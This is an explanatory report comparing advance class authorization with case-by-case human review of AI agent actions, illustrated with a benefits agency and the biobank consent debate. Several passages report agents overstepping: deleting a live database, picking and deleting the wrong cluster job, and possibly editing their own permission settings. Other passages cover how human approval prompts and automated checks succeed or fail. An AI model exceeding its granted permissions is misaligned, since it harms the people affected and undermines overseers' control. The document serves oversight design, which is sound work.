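# Broad prior authorization versus case-by-case review for high-volume AI actions

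## What it means to approve AI actions in advance

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or changing a record. When an organization uses agents on behalf of other people, or in ways that affect them, an authorizing body such as a board, regulator, committee or office has to decide what the agents may do. It can give permission in two ways. Under case-by-case review, a person or panel approves or refuses each proposed action before it happens. Under a class authorization, the body gives permission in advance for every action that fits a written description (the authorized class), and nobody approves the actions separately. Licensing offices and medical research committees faced the same choice long before AI, but agents make it harder to avoid because they act faster than a committee can review each action.

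### What counts as an action

A chatbot answers questions, while an agent plans, acts, checks the result and tries again in a loop until it finishes or needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

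Researchers often count an AI's actions by tool calls, where each use of a piece of software is one call. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from its customers' traffic. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and the typical case was an email to a customer. That small percentage is reassuring, but it still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample.

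A tool call is often too small a unit for deciding what to permit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. Reading the records requires one permission. Sending them to an outside service for processing requires another, because it gives that service access to the contents. Sharing the draft with a second agent for review and delivering the final version each require their own permission. Someone who approves "prepare the report" may mean to permit all of these actions or only the first. The sensible unit for an authorizing body to approve is therefore the change that matters to the person affected, however many tool calls it takes.

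### A benefits agency

Public benefits offer a realistic setting. In June 2026, the US Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, said agentic AI was ready for the agency's work, provided staff test it constantly and keep sampling what it does in live use. According to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, the tool he held up as a success was a modest chatbot that helps employees search policy documents.

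Suppose an agency goes further and lets AI agents change claimants' accounts. The agents make 100,000 account changes a day, more than one a second. The harm rate, meaning the share of actions that are seriously harmful, is 1 in 10,000, so 10 changes a day are seriously harmful.

Some changes can do more harm than others. Correcting an address is usually trivial and easy to undo, although a wrong correction can send a claimant's letters to a stranger. An error in adjusting a payment may leave a claimant short of rent if they get too little, or in debt if they get too much and the agency asks for it back. Wrongly closing an account stops the claimant's income, and it may be weeks before anyone fixes the mistake. The harm rate is an average over all these changes, so it doesn't show which types the 10 harmful changes are.

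### Consent and authorization

Consent is permission from the person an action affects, while authorization is permission from a body with the power to decide. In everyday use of an AI assistant, the person who approves an action also bears its consequences, so one approval provides both. At the benefits agency, the office's approval of the agents' work is authorization but not consent, because other people depend on the payments.

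European data protection law treats them as separate grounds. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right gives way in three situations: a contract makes the decision necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorizes the decision and lays down safeguards. Ireland's regulator, in the Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains that the safeguards may include a right to human intervention. An agency with a statute behind it thus has no need to pretend that claimants agreed. What it owes them is protection of another kind. (The regulation itself may change. EU member states have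 agreed a negotiating position on amendments, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October 2026 that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own.)

Engineers have run into the same gap. In *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a working draft for the internet's technical standards body, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a "data subject" as someone the data describes but who has no part in the authorization. One of their cases is an insurance claim that passes through four agents, from intake to payment. When an agent reads data about such a person, they would require the records to show this and to name whose authority permits it.

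Medical research has a worked-out answer to when a body may decide without asking the people affected, in trials that assign whole groups, such as hospital wards or towns, to one treatment or another. An anti-smoking campaign in the local media, for example, reaches every resident, and no one can meaningfully decline it. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) would let an ethics committee waive consent if the research is not feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. "Gatekeepers", the people who speak for a group or an institution, may give permission on its behalf if they have legitimate authority, but this does not replace the participants' consent, and gatekeepers should not give that consent by proxy. A companion paper, *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized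 trials*, exempts from the consent requirement people whom a trial affects only indirectly, such as patients whose doctors receive help in following treatment guidelines.

The analogy is imperfect, since an agency has a legal duty to run its accounts and a researcher has no duty to run a trial, but it still helps sort the examples. Address corrections plausibly meet both conditions, because asking claimants about every misspelled street name would be absurd and the risk is small. Account closures fail the risk condition. The agency may well have the legal power to close an account, but it is then relying on that power and cannot justify the closure by saying that the claimant would hardly mind. The exemption for indirect effects doesn't apply either, because the account holder is directly affected.

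Another reason for a body to decide is that the people concerned may be unable to judge. Some claimants can't because of illness or disability, and many more can't because the technology is too hard to understand. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. These professionals understood the agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and remained unsure what the agents did out of view. A claimant who had to approve each database operation would be in a far worse position. An agency has the staff and records to judge better, but that justifies its deciding only if it uses them.

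### How much one yes can cover

Computer security has separate terms for permission given beforehand and permission given on the spot. Zhou and Zhang define a *grant* as a delegation of part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an *approval* as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. A class authorization is therefore a grant. In Chen and colleagues' picnic example, the authority to book parks is a grant, while a record that the user agreed to one named park, on one date, for $25 is proof of approval for a single action.

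An approval can cover one action, everything an agent will ever do, or something in between. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the products pause at some point to ask a person for approval, and they differ widely in how much one approval covers.

The smallest unit of approval is a single command. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user by default approves each command before it runs. In ChatGPT Actions, which connect OpenAI's chatbot to outside services, the user approves the use of a particular service rather than the exact text of a command. Users of Devin, a software-writing agent, approve a plan of proposed steps as a whole and later review the finished code. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, also lets users grant permission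 once at the start of a session, which replaces many later requests.

The broader the approval, the less the approver knows about what the agent will do. A person who approves a command has seen what the agent is about to do. A session grant covers commands that nobody has seen, because the agent hasn't chosen them yet. Plans fall in between because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may find a new resource or switch tools after seeing intermediate results.

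Approval for a class of actions is broader still than approval for a session, and is limited by a description of the actions rather than a period of time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background set standing rules for four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each class, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". An institution can instead define a class by where the action takes place. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with a setting that lets agents edit files inside a user's project directories without asking, though they always need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. The developers worried that an agent that could write elsewhere might change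 its own permission settings.

The largest unit of approval is a whole deployment. Chen and colleagues describe a chain of agents that keeps an internet domain's security records up to date. The entire workflow runs unattended under a single permission from the domain's owner, though Chen and colleagues would limit that permission to one type of record on a fixed set of domains.

At the benefits agency, the units would look like this:

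| Unit | What one yes covers |
|---|---|
| Command | One write to one claimant's record |
| Tool | A use of the address-change function, whatever the agent enters there |
| Plan | All the steps that the agent proposes for one claimant's change of circumstances |
| Session | Everything one agent does in a working day |
| Class | Every address correction that fits a written description, by any agent on any day |
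| Deployment | Everything the agents do at the agency, account closures included |

### The dilemma

Approving actions in small units is safer in principle, but people may stop reviewing each request carefully. Wang and colleagues observe that one request to reorganize a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts, and that users turn into "OK-button machines". Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Many stop answering them altogether. In Anthropic's usage data, newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were not necessarily careless, since they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. But they had moved from approving actions to watching for trouble, which helps a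 claimant whose account closes overnight only if someone is watching. The number of bad actions a human reviewer stops has to be measured. At the agency, that reviewer would see on average 9,999 changes without serious harm for each harmful one.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a long run of approvals as evidence that a class of actions is safe to approve, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

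Approving many actions at once saves the reviewer work but risks giving the agent too much power. Chen and colleagues imagine a user who asks for help with a picnic and, a day later, receives a request without context for power to book parks and edit a calendar. Granting it, they write, "feels like signing a blank check." Wang and colleagues found that in most products, clicking "always allow" expands the agent's permissions and nothing later narrows them, a pattern they call scope creep. They trace the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to settings that let the agent write to real data during development.

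Some actions need approval in advance because they cannot wait for review. If malware takes over an employee's laptop, a security agent must already have the authority to disconnect it from the network immediately. But writing a rule for a class of actions doesn't guarantee that anyone has decided whether to allow them. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, so they still had to review the covered actions one at a time. They then approved most of those that went beyond what they had requested.

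A *hollow authorization* is a formal approval that no longer affects what the agents do, either because reviewers approve every action by reflex or because the approved class is so wide that it rules nothing out. At the benefits agency, all 10 harmful changes would go ahead every day with the agency's permission, whether a clerk clicked through 100,000 prompts or the agency issued a one-line order that "agents may maintain accounts."

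## What human review catches when actions come at machine speed

### The workload

If the benefits agency reviewed all 100,000 of a day's account changes before they happened, at 3 minutes each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours. A reviewer who works 6 hours a day can check 120 changes, so the agency would need about 834 reviewers on duty every day, weekends included. A formal panel that spends 20 minutes on each case would decide 18 a day and need 15 years to get through one day's changes.

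If the agency shortened each review to 10 seconds, 47 people could do the work, but each would have to make 2,160 decisions a day. Contract workers who check posts for social media companies already work under somewhat similar conditions, commonly reviewing hundreds of items a day with seconds for each.

Some real systems handle far more than 100,000 actions a day. The business software company Salesforce counts "agentic work units", which Futurum Group's *Salesforce Q2 FY 2027* describes as discrete tasks that agents carry out in live use, such as resolving a customer's case or updating a record. Salesforce (2026) reported 3.2 billion of them for May to July 2026, or about 35 million a day. The company reported 7.2 billion for the next three months, or about 78 million a day, though part of the rise comes from agents newly added to the count. The total covers many companies' agents, and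 plenty of the tasks must be trivial, but spending 3 minutes reviewing each of the 78 million daily tasks would still take about 650,000 people.

Reviewing only the risky actions requires a way to identify them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where it may work freely. The other 720 crossed the boundary and would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The same share at the agency would come to 7,200 changes a day, which 60 reviewers could handle. But the agency has no sandbox, because every account change alters a live record. Unless it can tell which changes are risky, reviewing 7.2% of all changes will find about 7.2% of the harmful ones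 at best.

Review is also expensive compared with the agents. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent, while the charge for using the AI model made up 20 to 25%. Pan's employer sells software to banks, and one agent is weak evidence for a general rule. An agency might still think the money well spent if the reviewers stopped most of the harm.

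### An experiment with planted commands

How much human review helps depends on the reviewers' catch rate, the share of harmful actions they stop. This is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody has a list of which actions were harmful. An experimenter can get around this by planting harmful actions and counting how many the reviewers stop.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused the agent's commands when prompted. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving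 it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only 6 that the check let through, so using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked the same share however long the session lasted.

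Fatigue can explain why the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it started so low. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved the dangerous command about five times in six. Automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine proposes and look less hard for grounds to reject it, may be part of the reason. Some testers may also not have understood the command. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise alongside reviewer fatigue as reasons users approve commands without grasping the consequences. Anthropic's experiment wasn't designed to separate these causes, but an agency would need to know which is at work. Shorter shifts and more breaks would reduce fatigue, but on these figures they would bring the catch rate back up to only about 17%.

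The testers may have done worse than the agency's reviewers would. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command, while a caseworker who knows that a family's rent is at stake may look harder. They may also have spent only seconds on each prompt, while the agency allows 3 minutes. In other ways their job was easier than real review, because they knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas a harmful account change can look normal. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code, built the check that did so well, and published the figures to explain why it was making that check the default.

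Records of real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

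If the agency's 834 reviewers did exactly as well as the testers, they would stop between one and two of the 10 harmful changes each day. This is an assumption, since nobody has run the experiment on benefits staff. The table shows how the number of changes stopped varies with the assumed rate.

| Assumed catch rate | Harmful changes stopped per day | Harmful changes that go ahead | Hours of review per harmful change stopped |
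|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.4 | 8.6 | 3,700 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2,900 |
| 50% (hypothetical careful caseworkers) | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |

Even the lower rates may overstate how much the agency's reviewers would catch, because they would see harm so rarely. Each tester met a dangerous command within a single session, while an agency reviewer would meet a seriously harmful change about once in 83 working days. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that reviewer would stop one about every 613 working days, or more than two years.

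### Approval rates and what they measure

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes such a high rate to mean that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention. A perfect reviewer at the agency, one who refused only the seriously harmful changes, would approve 99.99% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests that reach it, and boredom doesn't explain that rate. By this standard, 97% is too low, because it would mean refusing 3,000 changes a day, of which at most 10 could be seriously harmful. Some of the rest would contain smaller mistakes worth fixing, but many would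 be correct payments that claimants were waiting for.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language, which the user can compare with what they wanted. A single command may be only one step toward that purpose. The 39% is good evidence that people read plans, but a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another way of doing the job, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would stop.

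An agency could ask its reviewers to judge plans instead of individual account changes. If each plan covered five changes, the agency would have 20,000 plans a day to read and would need 167 reviewers. That is a fifth of the original workforce, and the reviewers would be more likely to pay attention, but many people would still be reading plans that are nearly all fine.

### Why repeated approval decays

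Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who have to approve agents' actions again and again start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he attributes the decline to the "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working. His example is an emergency room, where nurses respond to every alarm on their first day. After weeks of false alarms they let some go, and eventually they miss a real emergency.

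Rest won't fix this problem, because it comes from experience rather than tiredness. The nurse has learned that alarms usually mean nothing. The agency's reviewers would learn that approving without reading is almost always safe, and they would be right 9,999 times in 10,000. They might never hear about the exception, because a claimant whose payments stop will complain weeks later to another office, and by then the reviewer may have forgotten approving the change. Clubic, a French technology site, similarly says that when people approve agents' actions several times a minute, their reviewing can get worse unnoticed for a long time because no serious incident corrects it at once.

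Whole organizations can drift in the same way. Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog a warning about companies that let unreliable AI output trigger consequential actions and gradually skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Individual users go further and make the shortcut a setting. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. At OpenAI, Trębacz et al. found that a sizable minority of their colleagues allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because Python is a general programming language.

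Brandwine offers a practitioner's judgment and an analogy, with no measurements of his own. Amazon sells a platform for running agents that includes automated permission rules, so it stands to gain if customers agree with him. Still, Anthropic's testers showed the decline he predicts.

His own company still uses human review. In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that in that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

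The two positions can be reconciled. Brandwine objects to making people approve a stream of single actions. Under the sign-off rule, an experienced engineer reviews a complete change, which is closer to judging a plan, and that engineer may well know that the wiki is out of date. But senior engineers are scarce, and if AI tools multiply the number of code changes, the sign-offs will start to resemble the approval prompts Brandwine objects to.

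### What a person can add

Individual review still has value because a person can notice a problem that no rule anticipated and refuse the action. Such refusals also help the people who build automated checks. When Anthropic first tested its check, it gathered 52 examples of real agents overstepping, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

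People who know the situation are often better than an automated check at judging what someone agreed to. In one of the incidents behind Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A benefits agent could make the same mistake with two claimants called Maria Santos. The closure request would be genuine and the form correctly filled in, but a caseworker who had spoken to one of them that morning would know that the agent had the wrong account. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and it concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully.

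Review before an action seldom gives the affected person a hearing, which is another purpose of individual review. In 3 minutes the agency's reviewer can read the record and the proposed change, but can't call the claimant, who probably doesn't know a change is coming. If the agency wants to hear from people whose accounts it closes, it has to notify them and give them someone to talk to. It can do that without having anyone approve the other 99,000-odd changes.

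The remaining argument for human review is that it makes a named person answerable if, say, an account closes wrongly, but the reviewer may be the wrong person to hold responsible. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that keeping a "human in the loop" can amount to "liability laundering", and it wants people to be accountable at every stage of an AI system's development. At the agency, managers would have chosen the agents, set the pace and allowed 3 minutes per change, but the clerk who approved the bad change would take the blame.

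Amazon's alternative keeps responsibility with the person who deployed the agent, even if nobody approved the particular step. Each agent has its own identity, so the log shows which employee it acted for. At the agency, that would be the official who put the agents to work. A name in a log may not satisfy the law, however. Clubic notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for demonstrable human oversight of high-risk systems and makes no exception for systems that act quickly.

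### Errors that no single case reveals

Even if the agency found reviewers who never tired, they would still see the changes one at a time. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, argues that this is the wrong way to look at decisions made in bulk. Her subject is content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform removes. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) says that enforcing rules at that scale is a matter of probability and there will always be errors. The question is how many errors to accept and of what kind.

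Most proposals for regulating platforms borrow from the courts by giving users notice, reasons and an appeal, so that somebody reconsiders each disputed post. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that this approach produces "accountability theatre", because the most important decisions come before any post is in dispute, when a company designs the product, trains its automated filters and chooses how strict to make them. In an interview on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), Douek estimated that Facebook had made some 300,000 removal decisions since the conversation began.

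Her argument applies well to the benefits agency. Suppose all 10 harmful changes on a given day have the same cause: a doctor's form has a new layout, so the agents misread the date on it and stop payments to people who are still ill. Anyone who saw the 10 cases together would spot the pattern. But if the agency divides the day's changes at random among 834 reviewers, on about 19 days in 20 no reviewer will see more than one of the 10. A reviewer who gets one will see a single stopped payment, with a date on file that seems to justify it.

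Sometimes nothing is wrong with the individual case. Douek's example is the Russian influence campaign around the 2016 US election, in which most posts were unobjectionable and the problem was how the accounts worked together. A fraud that redirected 50 claimants' letters to one building would look similar. Each address correction would be in order, so a reviewer would have no reason to refuse it.

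Complaints don't fill the gap, because the people who complain aren't a fair sample of those affected. Douek cites a quarterly report from the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Facebook's decisions, in which users who wanted their own posts restored outnumbered those who wanted someone else's taken down by 20 to 1. She sees no reason to think Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People just care more about their own posts. At the agency, underpaid claimants will appeal, but overpaid ones mostly won't, at least until the agency asks for the money back. If the agency judged its agents by appeals alone, it would conclude that they almost never overpay.

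Some choices also can't be made by any one reviewer. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and ended up removing posts by volunteers who were sewing them, but a looser rule would have let more counterfeit masks through. The agency faces a similar choice when it decides how suspicious a change of bank details must look before an agent holds the payment. A stricter threshold delays more honest claimants but sends less money to thieves. If reviewers decide case by case, each will strike that balance for themselves, and nobody will have decided how much of each error the agency is willing to accept.

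Douek's critics think she pushes the contrast too far. In her 2023 reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Kate Klonick accepts that content moderation is a complex system. But she treats protections for individuals as a complement to systemic ones, and warns that forcing a choice between them puts the individual protections at risk.

An Oversight Board case gives both sides some support. Facebook had deleted a user's post but left up a nearly identical one by the news channel Al Jazeera. It restored the user's post as soon as the Board took the case. The Board ruled that the deletion was wrong, but it also recommended an independent examination of how Facebook moderates content in Arabic and Hebrew, as Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale Starting with Israel and Palestine* recounts. One person's appeal exposed a possible fault in the system, but finding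 out whether the fault was real, and how large, required reviewing many decisions together.

Benefits differ from social media in ways that strengthen Klonick's side. There is usually a right answer about whether a claimant qualifies for a payment, while people will always disagree about which speech is harmful. Douek is probably right to doubt that anyone gains much from appealing a decision about a six-month-old Facebook post, but someone who has gone six months without benefits gains a great deal, because the agency can restore the income and pay the arrears.

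Her argument therefore counts much more against approving every change in advance than against hearing the people who were harmed. Hearing them is also a far smaller task. A panel that decides 18 cases a day could hear all 10 of the claimants seriously harmed that day, provided someone had found those 10 among the 100,000.

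## Whether a broad advance yes is real permission: the biobank debate

If nobody can usefully review 100,000 account changes a day, the benefits agency will have to approve changes it hasn't seen. Medical ethicists have argued for two decades about whether this kind of advance approval is real permission. Their debate is about biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records from many people for researchers to use over many years.

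### Samples for studies that nobody can describe yet

Before someone joins an ordinary medical study, the researchers explain who they are, what the study is for and what risks it carries, and the person gives or refuses informed consent. A biobank can't explain most of this when it takes a sample, because most of the studies that will use the sample don't exist yet. In *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) mention two developments that surprised the field: researchers came to want the whole genome of every sample, and drug companies began investing in collections started with public money.

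Specific consent, the obvious remedy, would require the biobank to go back to every donor before every study. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) points out that biobank samples may go into dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. Some donors will have moved or died, and if those who reply differ from those who don't, the results will be biased. Frequent requests may also lead people to agree without reading, as happens with approval prompts.

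Most biobanks therefore use some version of broad consent, in which the donor agrees once to unspecified future research under stated rules and oversight. This is narrower than blanket consent, which would permit any use. For example, the 500,000 people who joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010 agreed to "health-related research in the public interest" by academic or commercial researchers anywhere in the world, and they may withdraw at any time.

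### Whether a vague yes is still consent

Hofmann, in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, argues that it isn't. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People consent only if they are competent, choose freely and understand what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can understand a study that nobody has planned.
3. So donors who say yes to future studies haven't consented to them, and calling their yes "consent" gives those studies a legitimacy they haven't earned.

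Hofmann responds to Mats Hansson and others, who defend broad consent on three conditions: the biobank handles the data safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves each new study. He doubts all three. He argues that nobody can judge how safe information is without knowing how people will later use it. Swedish investigators looking for the killer of the foreign minister Anna Lindh used a sample from a biobank that existed to diagnose an inherited disease. Donors who never hear about the studies have no occasion to withdraw, and telling them about each one in detail would be as much work as specific consent. Ethics boards also make mistakes. In Norway, a regional committee approved a diabetes study that tested newborn babies' genes. The study broke the national law on genetic testing, which emerged only after parents raised concerns.

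Hofmann also thinks that people tend to stretch broad consent to cover more than the donor agreed to. Hansson and his colleagues had argued that when donors agree to cancer research, researchers may also use their samples in other kinds of study, since the donors never refused. Hofmann asks whether someone who agreed to give £900 to cancer research has also agreed to give £9,000.

Yet Hofmann wouldn't stop the research. He accepts that people may give an "authorisation" based on limited knowledge, under conditions such as outside assessment and a right to withdraw. He objects to calling this consent, because the word suggests that no ethical problem remains. His doubts about the safeguards also apply to a benefits agency that authorizes its agents' work, but his objection to the word doesn't, because the agency doesn't claim that claimants consented.

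In *Broad consent is informed consent*, Sheehan (2011) replies that people often make informed choices without knowing the particulars. Someone who is late for dinner may ask a friend to order: "You decide for me. I don't eat seafood or sprouts." The diner doesn't know which dish will come but does know the friend, and a person who delegates a choice needs to know about whoever will make it. A biobank donor likewise needs to know what the biobank is for, who decides which studies go ahead, and how they decide.

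Manson, in *The ethics of biobanking*, adds that no consent is completely specific. Even in an ordinary study, participants agree to types of action by anyone in a certain role, and nobody asks them again when a new researcher joins the team. He wonders whether critics would have felt differently if broad consent had been called "restricted consent".

Members of the public seem to agree with Sheehan. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports a survey about a woman who donates eggs to research. Respondents judged her consent valid whether she had received broad or specific information, though they rated it slightly lower on average when the information was broad (5.79 against 6.49). They thought her autonomy depended more on whether the clinic followed her wishes about how the eggs were used.

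Sheehan has the better argument on the concept, since Hofmann's first two premises would rule out much ordinary delegation. But the restaurant example also shows how much a delegated yes depends on the delegate. The friend reads the menu and picks one dish. If the friend instead told the kitchen to send out anything without seafood or sprouts, nobody would be choosing on the diner's behalf, and only the two exclusions would protect the diner.

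### The right to control one's samples

A different objection, which Manson takes from the legal scholar Timothy Caulfield, would hold even if broad consent were fully informed. People have a right to control what others do with their bodies and personal information, even after saying yes. If a woman lends a friend her camera and then sees a storm warning, she can call to say that the camera mustn't go out in the rain. Donors who gave broad consent can't do this, because they don't know which studies are under way and can object to one only by withdrawing from them all. On this argument, broad consent takes away a right that specific consent respects.

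Manson accepts that the right exists and that specific consent gives donors more control. He denies that broad consent violates the right, because it isn't wrong to ask someone for a permission they can't later adjust. Someone who needs a car to visit a sick relative on Sunday may ask the owner for a firm promise, and the owner can say no. Similarly, if a medical trial needs four blood samples in four weeks, a participant who would rather give two can refuse to join or can drop out, but can't change the study. Researchers would wrong donors by using their samples without asking at all.

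He concludes only that donors lose no right when a biobank offers broad consent, not that biobanks should choose it. His whole argument depends on the donor's freedom to refuse.

### Letting donors design their own consent

Some ethicists would rather give donors more control than argue about whether they are owed it. Tiered consent lets donors choose which categories of research to allow, such as cancer research but not commercial research. Dynamic consent lets donors follow the biobank's work and change their permissions at any time through a website or app.

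Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose meta-consent, in which people decide how and when they want to be asked for consent. Manson's *The biobank consent debate* gives the example of a donor who gives blanket consent to publicly funded national research on non-genetic data, wants a separate request for each study of their genome, and refuses all commercial use. People would first make these choices when they reach adulthood and would be reminded every few years to review them. Ploug and Holm argue that people differ in their interests and in how much they trust researchers, and that respecting their autonomy includes respecting how they prefer to consent.

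| Model | What the donor decides | Who decides on a later study |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Each study, after hearing what it is | The donor |
| Broad | Once, for research under stated rules | The biobank or a committee |
| Blanket | Once, for any use | Whoever holds the sample |
| Tiered | Once, category by category | The biobank or a committee, within the chosen categories |
| Dynamic | As often as the donor likes | The donor, or a committee if the donor prefers |
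| Meta-consent | How to be asked about each category | Whoever the donor's settings name |

Manson replies that a preference doesn't create a duty. Donors might like a free laptop, but that doesn't oblige the biobank to give them one. Consent rules have to balance the interests of donors, researchers and future patients, so letting each donor pick a system doesn't settle what the rules should be, just as letting taxpayers pick their own tax regime wouldn't settle the right level of tax. Offering donors a choice may also be expensive and delay research. Even if most donors choose broad consent, the biobank needs a way to contact those who don't. If 30,000 donors want a request for every study, researchers can't use each sample until its donor responds. Manson admits that nobody has reliable figures for the expense or the delays.

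He also rejects the appeal to autonomy. He argues that researchers must inform people and ask their permission because the research would otherwise violate their rights, and that this duty doesn't extend to promoting autonomy in general. But he concedes that if hardly anyone would donate without meta-consent, biobanks would have a strong practical reason to offer it.

Sheehan and colleagues ask who should have the authority to set the options donors choose from. Airline passengers decide whether to board, but they can't redirect the plane once it is taxiing, because safety and efficiency depend on a fixed plan. A sandwich shop lets customers pick every filling because they know best what they want for lunch. Sheehan and colleagues think research is more like the flight, since it takes expertise to design and donors who change their minds midway can spoil it for future patients.

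The comparison works for the design of a study but less well for a donor's moral objections. A donor can object to their genome being used to develop weapons without claiming to know more epidemiology than the researchers. Mikkelsen and colleagues see the appeal of letting such a donor require a separate request for research with military uses. But they worry that the biobank may be unable to honor the categories donors choose, because research rarely divides neatly into public and private, or national and international.

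Giving people more choices may not lead them to make more decisions. Sheehan and colleagues expect that some donors would tire of the requests and agree to everything, which would be broad consent by default. Participants in Yan's study likewise approved most of their AI agents' overreaching requests.

### Consent to a way of deciding

Several defenders of broad consent now treat it as consent to governance rather than a vague agreement to research. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes it this way, with the donor agreeing that a particular body, working under particular rules, will decide about future studies. Sheehan and colleagues develop the idea with a governing body that includes patients and members of the public and interprets the purpose donors originally agreed to. It keeps donors informed without asking them to decide about each study, and goes back to them in special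 circumstances, such as a change in who may have access.

Mikkelsen and colleagues give a good reason for focusing on governance. Specific consent developed to address the physical risks of a particular study, such as injury or infection. Once a donor has given blood to a biobank, those risks are largely over. The remaining risks are that personal data will leak or that researchers will use the sample in a way that offends the donor's values. Both depend more on how the biobank is run than on the details of any one study, so a donor who knows the biobank's rules may understand the main risks better than one who reads a hundred study descriptions.

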